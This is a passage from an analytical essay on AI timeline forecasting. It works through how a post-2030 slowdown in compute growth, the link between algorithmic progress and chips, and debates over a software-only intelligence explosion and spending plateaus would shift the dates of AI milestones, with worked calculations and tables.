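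For now OpenAI is spending faster than it planned. *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that its spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. In the model, the growth of the time horizon over any period depends only on the total growth in R&D compute over that period. If OpenAI merely buys compute earlier, AI reaches the milestones of the next few years sooner, but it reaches those of the 2030s sooner only if OpenAI also ends the decade with more compute than it planned.

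## If chips slow, do algorithms slow too, and how far does the date move?

Modellers make one of three assumptions about algorithms when chips become scarce. In the biological anchors model, algorithms keep improving at their own pace. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute. In the Full Takeoff Model, algorithms keep improving because AI does more of the research.

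### An illustration

Suppose that from the start of 2027 training compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 3.0x a year, the rates Epoch AI measured. These numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Effective compute then grows by

$$\log_{10}3.6+\log_{10}3.0=0.556+0.477=1.033\ \text{OOMs a year,}$$

and developers gain 3.10 OOMs by the start of 2030. At that point spending stops growing. Compute rises only because chips get cheaper, by 1.32x a year, which means that FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years. That is 0.121 OOMs a year.

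If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, effective compute grows by $0.121+0.477=0.598$ OOMs a year after the break. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, it falls to $0.121/0.556=21.7\%$ of its old rate, or 0.103 OOMs (1.27x) a year, and effective compute grows by 0.224 OOMs a year.

A milestone that needs $G$ OOMs more than developers had at the start of 2027, where $G$ is more than 3.10, arrives in the year

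$$2030+\frac{G-3.10}{\text{growth after the break}}.$$

If the gap is 5 OOMs, 1.90 OOMs remain in 2030. Closing them takes $1.90/0.598=3.2$ years if algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth, and $1.90/0.224=8.5$ years if it is proportional to compute growth. If the gap is 8 OOMs, 4.90 remain, which take 8.2 years in the first case and 21.9 years in the second.

| Gap | No break | Independent algorithms | Proportional algorithms |
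|---|---|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2029.9 | 2029.9 | 2029.9 |
| 5 OOMs | 2031.8 | 2033.2 | 2038.5 |
| 8 OOMs | 2034.7 | 2038.2 | 2051.9 |

A gap of 3 OOMs closes in late 2029, so a slowdown after 2030 doesn't change its date. For wider gaps, the assumption about algorithms matters more than the chip slowdown. With a gap of 5 OOMs, slower chips alone delay the date by 1.4 years, and slower algorithms add another 5.3. With a gap of 8, slower chips add 3.5 years and slower algorithms another 13.7. Each OOM takes about a year before the break. After it, each takes 1.7 years if only chips slow and 4.5 if algorithms slow too.

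The proportional dates are somewhat too late because algorithmic progress would slow with a lag. If half of the remaining adjustment happens every two years, the gap of 5 closes in 2034.6, about four years before its proportional date, and the gap of 8 closes in 2047.1, about five years before its own.

### The same calculation with an uncertain requirement

Suppose instead that the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 12 OOMs. The chance of crossing it in a given year is that year's growth divided by 12:

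$$\frac{1.033}{12}=8.6\%,\qquad \frac{0.598}{12}=5.0\%,\qquad \frac{0.224}{12}=1.9\%.$$

A forecaster in 2027 would put the chance of reaching the milestone at 8.6% for each year before the break. For each year after it, the chance is 5.0% if algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth and 1.9% if it is proportional. If 2030 comes without the milestone, the first 3.10 OOMs, which accounted for 26% of the probability, are ruled out. The chance for the following year then rises to 6.7% in the independent case and 2.5% in the proportional case.

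| Probability that the milestone has arrived | No break | Independent algorithms | Proportional algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028.2 | 2028.2 | 2028.2 |
| 25% | 2029.9 | 2029.9 | 2029.9 |
| 50% | 2032.8 | 2034.9 | 2042.9 |
| 75% | 2035.7 | 2039.9 | 2056.3 |
| 90% | 2037.5 | 2042.9 | 2064.4 |

A slowdown in compute growth does not move the early part of the distribution. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth, the median moves two years later and the 90th percentile five years later, and the milestone has a 76% chance of arriving by 2040. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the median moves ten years later and the 90th percentile 27 years later, and the milestone has a 45% chance of arriving by 2040.

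A forecaster who spreads the requirement over 6 orders of magnitude instead of 12 has a median of 2029.9 in every column, because developers cover more than half of that range by 2030. The 90th percentile still moves, from 2032.2 if compute growth doesn't slow to 2040.3 if it slows and algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

### What past data show about algorithms and chips

Past growth rates cannot show which assumption is right. Compute and algorithms have both advanced quickly for a decade, so forecasters cannot tell from the trends whether one depends on the other. The data on algorithms are also coarse. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that forecasters have only an average growth rate for software and have to assume that progress was steady.

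Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked instead at how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have shifted heavily towards compute if it can easily replace researchers, but hardly at all if research needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu used 27 company-years of data on headcounts, pay, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. This is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

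The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58, which suggests that the two are strong substitutes. The second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest training run. Training runs have grown so fast that each of these experiments has become more expensive relative to researchers' pay. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress without more frontier-sized experiments.

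The data are too weak to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that is nearly the reverse, with 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over the years, their result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because their assumption holds the number of those experiments fixed.

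Algorithms that help only at scale are further evidence of a link between compute growth and algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer brought much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. A developer whose compute stopped growing would miss such gains and find it harder to notice which new ideas offer them. Cunningham and colleagues give that paper's estimates of algorithmic progress as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, so progress at small scale is less than half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If a developer with a fixed amount of compute could expect something like the lower rate, its algorithmic progress would slow by more than half, even with as many researchers and experiments as before.

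Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by 1.1x in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP and by 4x in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Comparing algorithms across that whole range would credit them with gains that came from scale. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead compare algorithms every few months. At 3.6x a year, compute grows by only about 1.4x in a quarter, so little of the gain they measure would come from scale. He asks the companies to publish the data that would check this guess.

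### The dispute over a software-only singularity

If AI can do the research, chips may not hold algorithms back. Whether this could lead to a software-only singularity depends first on the returns to research, $r$, which the Full Takeoff Model sets at 1.25 for algorithms. Suppose AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. A doubling of efficiency then lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they produce $r$ further doublings. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

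Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that returns could be high enough. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with error ranges that extend below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns stayed at that level and no other bottleneck appeared.

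These estimates treat researchers as the only input to research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes to compute. If research depends on compute in the same proportion, AI researchers contribute only the remaining third, and every estimate of $r$ falls by a factor of three, to a range of 0.4 to 0.6, well short of the threshold. Whether the data imply an explosion therefore depends on how much research relies on compute for experiments.

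Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A company could randomly assign teams different compute budgets and measure how much each discovers, or test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the largest tests. Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence on compute "mixed". They think an explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, but they do not know whether this is the case.

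The most detailed case against a compute bottleneck is Tom Davidson's, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with the sceptics' own equation, which has the same form as the AI Futures Model's equation for experiments:

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

$Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is compute, $L$ is cognitive labour, and all three equal 1 today. If $\rho$ is negative, $K$ stays fixed and $L$ grows without limit, $Y$ approaches a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$. Sceptics at Epoch AI had cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a $\rho$ of −0.4. At that value, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about six times as fast as today.

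Davidson thinks such a low ceiling is implausible. Estimates for manufacturing come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Economists tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, as firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. Algorithms have also kept improving even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen for a decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips.

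That last observation is the best of these because it is about AI research, not factories. It counts against the version of the bottleneck argument in which only frontier-sized experiments matter. It does not show that algorithms would keep improving if total compute stopped growing, since total compute grew throughout. Davidson's range for $\rho$ is −0.2 to 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. He bases that range mostly on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion, defined as a gain of at least 5 OOMs of effective compute in under a year without more hardware.

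More copies of an AI may also be worth less than the equation implies. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compares experiments in which many agents work in parallel, though he admits there are few of them. Extra agents get through a list of problems faster, but they add little when the problem is harder, and the gain may stop altogether. If he is right, progress depends on better AI rather than more copies, and better AI takes training runs. Chips also limit the number of copies, and a chip that runs an agent is unavailable for an experiment. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

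Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback is now. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about 3x a year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency grows by a factor of $e$, or about 15 points for each OOM.
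- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one more point raises research effort, and nobody has measured it.

Progress sustains itself without more chips or people if the product exceeds 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than $1/6.5\approx15\%$. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when coding agents were new. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which over 16 points is $\ln 4/16\approx9\%$ a point, below the 15% threshold.

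The margin is uncertain in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Using twofold instead, the top of the range in a METR survey, gives a result of 4%. But they also list an estimate that algorithms have been improving 10x a year, counting everything after pre-training. Using 10x instead of 3x would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. They expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

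GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, finds a software explosion in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress explains nearly half of the uncertainty in the outcome. Tadepalli notes that his model leaves out the ways a shortage of training or experiment compute could prevent an explosion. The 49% estimate therefore assumes that no such shortage would prevent one, which is disputed.

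### What happens when the chips disappear

Simulations with the AI Futures Model cover a harsher case than a slowdown, in which a developer suddenly loses 90% of its R&D compute and gets no more chips afterwards. The cut is spread evenly over experiments, AI researchers and training. In the median simulation, progress is about 6 times slower than for a developer that keeps its compute but also gets no more, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median falls to about 5 times slower.

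The result follows from a short calculation. Training slows by a factor of 10. Research slows by some factor $f$, which is smaller if labour can partly replace compute. The developer takes longer to reach each level of capability and has found better algorithms by the time it gets there, which wins back some of the loss. With $\beta$ again describing how much harder improvements become, the overall slowdown is

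$$N=10^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}\,f^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Take $\beta=0.5$. Progress would slow by a factor of 2.2 if algorithms did not depend on compute ($f=1$), and by a factor of 10 if research slowed as much as compute ($f=10$). The AI Futures Model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so $f$ is about 4.5 and the slowdown is 5.8. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how a company might pace its AI development, uses a power of one half, so that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, which gives $f=3.2$ and a slowdown of 4.6.

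Even a model in which AI does the research thus ends up closer to the proportional case than to the independent one. In the model, experiment compute limits research far more than labour does during takeoff. This dependence comes from a poll of AI researchers, so the result is only as reliable as their guesses.

### How AI labour would change the dates

Suppose, in the illustration, that algorithms slow in proportion to compute but developers get an unlimited supply of AI researchers in 2030. If $\rho$ is negative, research effort jumps to its ceiling and then grows only with compute. Algorithms make a one-time gain of a fixed number of OOMs, and growth returns to roughly the proportional rate. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's returns to research, a ceiling of 32 adds $0.95\times\log_{10}32=1.43$ OOMs.

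| $\rho$ | Ceiling on research speed | One-off gain | Gap of 5 closes | Gap of 8 closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra AI labour | – | 0 | 2038.5 | 2051.9 |
| −0.4 | 6x | 0.7 OOMs | 2035.3 | 2048.7 |
| −0.2 | 32x | 1.4 OOMs | 2032.1 | 2045.5 |
| −0.1 | 1,024x | 2.9 OOMs | soon after 2030 | 2039.1 |

AI labour can cancel most or all of the delay for the narrower gap. For a gap of 8, even with a thousandfold ceiling, the date is still four years later than with no break, about the same as if algorithms were independent of compute. AI labour could shorten the delay further only by escaping the ceiling. That could happen if $\rho$ were zero or higher and returns to research were high enough, or if better algorithms reduced the compute each experiment needs, because each gain would then allow more experiments as well as more researchers. The second route fails in Whitfill and Wu's frontier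 version, where better algorithms enlarge the frontier run by as much as they enlarge the experiments.

The dates in the table are the earliest possible under each value of $\rho$, because the gain would take time to arrive and a milestone cannot benefit from AI researchers that exist only after developers reach it. If the gap of 5 OOMs leads to the first AI that can do AI research unaided, developers have to cross it with only partial help from AI, and the date stays closer to 2038. The full gain applies to later milestones, such as superintelligence.

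In the version with an uncertain requirement, a gain of 1.43 OOMs moves every date after the break 6.4 years earlier. The median moves from 2042.9 to 2036.6 and the 90th percentile from 2064.4 to 2058.0.

The possibility of a software-only singularity moves the median much more than the 90th percentile. Suppose there is a 25% chance, the middle of Davidson's range, that one closes any remaining gap by the start of 2034, and that otherwise algorithms slow in proportion to compute. The median then falls from 2042.9 to 2034.0. The 90th percentile falls only from 2064.4 to 2062.6, because nearly all the late dates come from the 75% of cases without a singularity.

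## Is a plateau, a gradual slowdown or continued exponential growth the better assumption?

For the early 2030s, a gradual slowdown is the best single assumption. Calculations that assume a plateau end up close to a gradual slowdown once forecasters update them, and in the most detailed argument for a return to fast growth, that return comes after AI has automated much of the economy. But no single curve accounts for investors deciding how much to spend after 2030 based on what AI can do by then.

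### A plateau at the end of the decade

The case for a plateau is based on cost. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, made this case in *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025). He looked at the largest training systems, meaning all the chips a developer can use for one run, plus their buildings and power supply.

| Year | Leading training system | Cost to build | FLOP per second | Compute of one run (FLOP) |
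|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | – | $7\times10^{18}$ | $2\times10^{25}$ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | $10^{20}$ | $3\times10^{26}$ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | $1.1\times10^{21}$ | $4\times10^{27}$ |
| 2028, on trend | – | $140 billion | $1.5\times10^{22}$ | $5\times10^{28}$ |
| 2030, on trend | – | $770 billion | – | – |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed of the leading system rises 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Nesov estimates that the system's cost grows 2.35x a year and that a dollar buys about 1.4x as much compute each year. He calls the $140 billion system of 2028 borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion for the 2030 system unless AI had become far more capable by then.

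Once spending stops rising, only the 1.4x from cheaper compute remains. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4, and another 2,000-fold increase would take

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 1.4}\approx 22.6\ \text{years,}$$

or until about 2050. Developers would need more than two decades to repeat what they had done in six years.

Nesov thinks the second increase would also achieve less, because developers will have run out of natural text. The most compute-efficient models, which use only a small part of their network for each word, need several times more text for their size than older designs. He estimates that a run of $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP would need up to 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments), while two recent open models used 36 and 40 trillion. To reach 1,400 trillion, developers would have to repeat 40 trillion tokens 35 times, but they can repeat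 text only about five times with little loss.

### The calculation against 2026 spending

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about twice the cost of building Nesov's system for that year. The trend requires a 5-gigawatt (GW) training system in 2028, and *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a later forum post, estimates that a system of that size costs $50 billion or more per year. OpenAI reportedly plans to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, so it at least intends to spend enough.

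The 2030 system, however, would cost $770 billion, nearly all of the $856 billion that OpenAI's July presentation lists for all compute from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI also plans to spend less on research compute in 2030 than in 2029. The financial evidence from 2026 therefore supports Nesov's trend up to 2028 and his break soon after.

Nesov's argument also assumes that AI does not become a transformative commercial success first. In the discussion below his post, he estimates that a company selling something mildly useful to everyone in the world earns around $100 billion a year, roughly enough to pay for a $200 billion, 5 GW campus every two years. To spend much more, AI companies would have to take in part of what the world spends on wages, which is tens of trillions of dollars.

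Revenue is approaching that level sooner than he expected. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives $50 billion a year by 2030 as a very conservative estimate of the leading company's revenue, but OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in 2026. If it triples again, it will exceed $100 billion in 2027. Growth beyond that point would be the first good evidence against a plateau.

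Even a short delay to the plateau matters, because one more year of growth at 3.55x increases compute as much as 3.8 years at 1.4x. Each year of delay therefore brings every later level of compute forward by about 2.8 years.

### How fast compute grows on the plateau

Several readers of Nesov's post disputed the 1.4x figure. One calculated growth in compute by multiplying growth in compute per square millimetre of chip by growth in the chip area that factories produce. If compute per square millimetre grows by 1.2x a year and chip area by 1.3x, compute grows by 1.56x a year even after investment slows.

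Nesov reached nearly the same rate by comparing AI with the dot-com boom. The largest projects around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year. If AI investment recovers in the same way, a training system in 2050 would cost about $840 billion, and developers would complete the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045 instead of 2050. He thinks spending would fall in the early 2030s, when many AI companies would go bankrupt, and then grow faster from a lower level.

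Another reader thought 1.4x was too high because if total spending on chips stops growing, so do the research budgets of Nvidia and other chipmakers, and chips would improve much more slowly. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, but said that chip advances take many years, so today's research may still lead to better chips in the 2030s. If chip research grows only as fast as the economy, a 2,000-fold increase would take at least 49 years at the rate given by the Full Takeoff Model.

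Lower profit margins for Nvidia would reduce costs only once. Nesov estimates that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by about 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

### A gradual slowdown

*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* assumes a gradual slowdown instead of a sudden break. It uses the same trend as Nesov but projects training systems of only 2 GW in 2028, and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. By 2030, developers would reach the compute that the trend requires in 2028. Starting from Nesov's 2026 system, compute would grow about 1.9x a year from 2026 to 2030, down from 3.55x a year before that.

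Longer lead times also support assuming a gradual slowdown. However, the largest single site has so far grown in line with the faster trend, which would bring it to about 5 GW in 2028.

A plateau and a gradual slowdown after 2030 are similar assumptions. The table shows how much training compute grows over ten years at each rate.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Growth from 2030 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
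| Nesov's plateau | 1.4x | 1.5 OOMs |
| Nesov's revised path | 1.55x | 1.9 OOMs |
| Longer lead times, or limits on lithography | about 1.7x | 2.3 OOMs |
| Continued exponential growth | 3.55x | 5.5 OOMs |

The three slow paths differ from one another by less than one order of magnitude, but all of them fall more than three orders of magnitude below the old trend. Choosing the wrong slow path is therefore a much smaller mistake than wrongly assuming that the old trend continues.

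Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, also expects a slowdown, but his argument is about how much progress compute produces, not how much compute there is. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he predicts appreciable slowing in 2027 and later. Developers get steady gains only from exponentially growing inputs, and he thinks the gains from adding compute to pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from text) are already tapering off, with those from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use soon to follow. He estimates that developers could expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute they use for pretraining, and tenfold again after that. He expects compute scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020. He allows that a new form of scaling could take over, as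 new technologies have repeatedly done for Moore's law.

If Ord is right that each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute now achieves less, that effect multiplies with a slowdown in compute growth. For example, if growth falls from 3.55x to 1.7x a year, which is 42% of the old rate in OOMs, and each OOM achieves half as much, compute contributes about a fifth of what it did. METR has measured no such slowing so far, since time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. But Ord had predicted that METR's results might keep rising, partly because developers spend more compute on each answer.

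*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would stay fast even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP. Algorithms improve about 3x a year and hardware 1.4x, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithmic progress does not depend on chips.

It also assumes that gains in algorithms compound for many years, which *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* disputes. Nesov argues that gains from different years don't fully multiply, because many techniques stop helping as models get larger or as developers begin to care about other abilities. He cites a direct comparison in which six years of improvements to the transformer, the standard design for language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5, or 1.3x a year. At that rate, and with hardware improving 1.4x a year, effective compute would take 3.8 years to grow tenfold.

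Other participants objected that most improvements still work at larger scale, and one cited comparisons in which gains of about 4x a year had compounded for up to three years. The comparison Nesov cites also leaves out the sparse designs he discusses elsewhere, as he acknowledges, so 1.3x is probably too low.

### Will revenue restore fast growth?

OpenAI argues that compute growth can pay for itself, because more compute makes better models, better models earn more, and the revenue buys more compute. It has published graphs in which its compute and its revenue both triple each year. Ord doubts that the growth in compute causes the growth in revenue. Developers have to double compute about 20 times to halve a language model's prediction error, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if three times the compute always earned exactly three times the revenue. He thinks it more likely that revenue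 determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.

Compute and revenue both tripled again in 2026, if OpenAI spent as much as it planned, which fits either explanation. If compute drives revenue, a developer can borrow to keep compute growing through a year of weak revenue. But if Ord is right, compute growth slows soon after revenue growth does.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects AI revenue growth to slow. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he estimates that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year if it did all the work people can do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue, his measure of the AI industry, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven to eight years. He instead expects its growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after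 inflation. His median estimate for full automation of remote work is about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

A rough calculation suggests that the size of the slowdown matters, although Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% does not, because any slowdown leads to multi-decade timelines. Companies spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, which is 7.6 doublings short of $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year, spending reaches $20 trillion in 34 years if the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, and in 14 years if it falls by 15%. So far OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than Erdil's path allows, but a year and a half is too short to rule the path out.

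His argument about revenue per chip has held up better. In 2025 he calculated that the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT even though models had improved greatly. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it now has twice as many, revenue of $40 billion comes to about $12,000 for each. Revenue still grows mainly because companies use more chips, so a chip shortage would slow that growth.

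Erdil expects the number of chips available to run AI to limit automation too. If each human brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP a second, all human brains perform about $10^{25}$, while all of Nvidia's data centre chips could perform $4\times10^{21}$ at the end of 2024. The world's stock of AI chips would match the human total around 2033 if it grew 2.5x a year, or around 2042 if it grew 1.55x a year.

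The Dwarkesh Podcast introduces Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation start-up Mechanize, as expecting explosive growth even though their timelines run to 2045 or later. In Erdil's view, growth accelerates when a broadly automated economy reinvests its output in chips, factories and research. Because this can start only after AI has automated much of the economy, he thinks it does not bring full automation of remote work much closer. Before the acceleration starts, he assumes a gradual slowdown in compute growth. Davidson's model has the same feedback but starts it earlier.

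### Does the milestone come first?

Some forecasters think the shape of growth after 2030 hardly matters, because AI will reach the important milestones before then. Alexander makes this argument about Moore's law, and the AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts imply it for compute. Nesov does not particularly expect two decades of slow growth, but says he cannot confidently rule it out.

But even forecasters with short timelines leave a lot of probability for later dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by Ord, breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

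| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current US presidential term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

More than a third of the probability falls after early 2033, by which time a slowdown starting around 2030 would have had several years to delay the milestone. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gives only about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so growth after 2030 affects most of his forecast. The argument that the milestone will come before the slowdown is therefore a good reason to ignore the slowdown when estimating Kokotajlo's median, but not when estimating the chance of a late date.

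### One path or a distribution

A modeller who assumes a slowdown must also decide when it starts and how steep it is. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) wanted to replace Cotra's single growth rates with distributions that change over time.

Hobbhahn reran the model with a lower compute requirement and faster algorithms, and the median moved from 2052 to 2036. Because the model could not represent uncertain growth rates, he widened his personal forecast by hand. That forecast had a median of 2041, a 10th percentile of 2028 and a 75th percentile of 2058.

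One of his own inputs shows why he was right to worry. He had assumed that compute prices would halve more slowly than Cotra expected, but later wrote that this was probably a mistake. He had measured chips by their speed with high-precision numbers, while AI developers mostly use lower-precision formats and specialised circuits, which have improved faster. (By the end of 2023 he had also moved his median to 2030 or earlier.)

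The date of the break strongly affects when a milestone arrives. At the growth rates in the earlier illustration, effective compute grows by 1.03 OOMs a year before the break and, if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in chips, by 0.22 afterwards. A milestone 5 OOMs away at the start of 2027 would then arrive in late 2045 if the break comes in 2028, in mid-2038 if it comes in 2030, and in late 2031 if it comes in 2032. Moving the break from 2028 to 2032 therefore brings the milestone forward by 14 years.

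Uncertainty about growth after the break also makes the average date later. With the break in 2030, the remaining 1.9 OOMs take 8.5 years at the central rate. If the true rate is equally likely to be half as high or one and a half times as high, they take either 17 or 5.7 years, for an average of 11.3. Using only the central rate therefore underestimates the expected delay, even if that rate is a good central estimate.

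### What should set the ceiling?

Cotra and Davidson cap the cost of a training run at a share of GDP, which is simple but doesn't directly limit the cost of the system that performs the run. If chips last three years, a run of three and a half months uses about a tenth of the system's life, so the system costs about ten times as much as the run. On Nesov's trend, the cost of a run would reach Cotra's 1% of GDP around the end of 2031, when the system would cost about $3 trillion. No company could plausibly finance that without far higher revenue, so the GDP ceiling would take effect too late.

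Nesov bases his ceiling on what one company can earn and borrow, while readers who prefer a supply-side ceiling start from chip production. Nesov does not see how global chip supply determines one company's budget, because he considers the company's share of the chip market uninformative unless it is close to zero or one. His objection is reasonable for the largest training system in 2028, but it would no longer hold once a few companies together used most of the world's chips.

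If AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expected, they can raise a funding ceiling within months, but a supply ceiling can rise only as fast as manufacturers can build factories. One commenter on Nesov's post expected chip factories to reach their capacity around 2028 and concluded that progress would slow even with plenty of investment, unless AI sped up AI research or factory construction. A model needs to include both ceilings and apply the lower one in each year.

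### Weak AI and falling investment

Most exogenous models treat the compute requirement and the growth of compute as unrelated. A simulation that draws a high requirement, and so has mediocre AI in 2030, gets the same compute growth as one in which AI is already close to the milestone. But investors are more likely to cut spending if AI disappoints them. The wake-up in Davidson's model and the investor in GATE capture part of this link.

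The link matters because a slowdown costs much more time when the milestone is far away. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the milestone is equally likely to be 4 or 8 OOMs away, and that there is a 50% chance that spending plateaus in 2030. With the same growth rates as before, the four possible dates are:

| Gap | No plateau | Plateau in 2030 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 2030.9 | 2034.0 | 3 years |
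| 8 OOMs | 2034.7 | 2051.9 | 17 years |

The next table keeps the chance of a plateau at 50% overall and changes only how it depends on the gap.

| Chance of a plateau | Arrival by 2035 | Arrival after 2050 | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for either gap | 75% | 25% | 2037.9 |
| 20% for the small gap, 80% for the large one | 60% | 40% | 2040.0 |
| None for the small gap, certain for the large one | 50% | 50% | 2041.4 |

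The slow cases become slower while the fast ones stay fast. A modeller who draws the distance to the milestone and the availability of funding independently gives too much probability to middle cases, in which the milestone is close but money has run out, or the milestone is far away but investors keep paying.

It also changes what forecasters should conclude if spending plateaus. In the middle row, a plateau in 2030 raises the probability of the large gap from 50% to 80%. The plateau would be bad news about AI as well as about chips. A commenter on Nesov's post explicitly set aside this separate update when estimating how long progress would take to slow.

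How closely compute growth tracks AI's success depends on what causes the slowdown. If chip factories cannot keep up, compute growth slows even when AI is doing very well, so the correlation is weak. It is strong if investors lose confidence. But a crash would not necessarily undo much of the expansion. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that developers would still have at least a third of the compute they would otherwise have in 2031, because a company like Google could survive and take over its competitors' researchers and half-finished data centres. At 1.4x growth a year, a threefold loss would take 3.3 years to make up.

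*What happens if we have another AI winter?* adds that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind set out from the beginning to build AGI and would keep trying with less money. The post asks whether a funding crunch might mean AGI in 2040 instead of 2030. Researchers might also look harder for other methods if the present one stopped producing progress. Astral Codex Ten notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument against Cotra's long timelines. Such a search would shorten the slowest cases, but nobody can say by how much, because no trend predicts the discovery it depends on.
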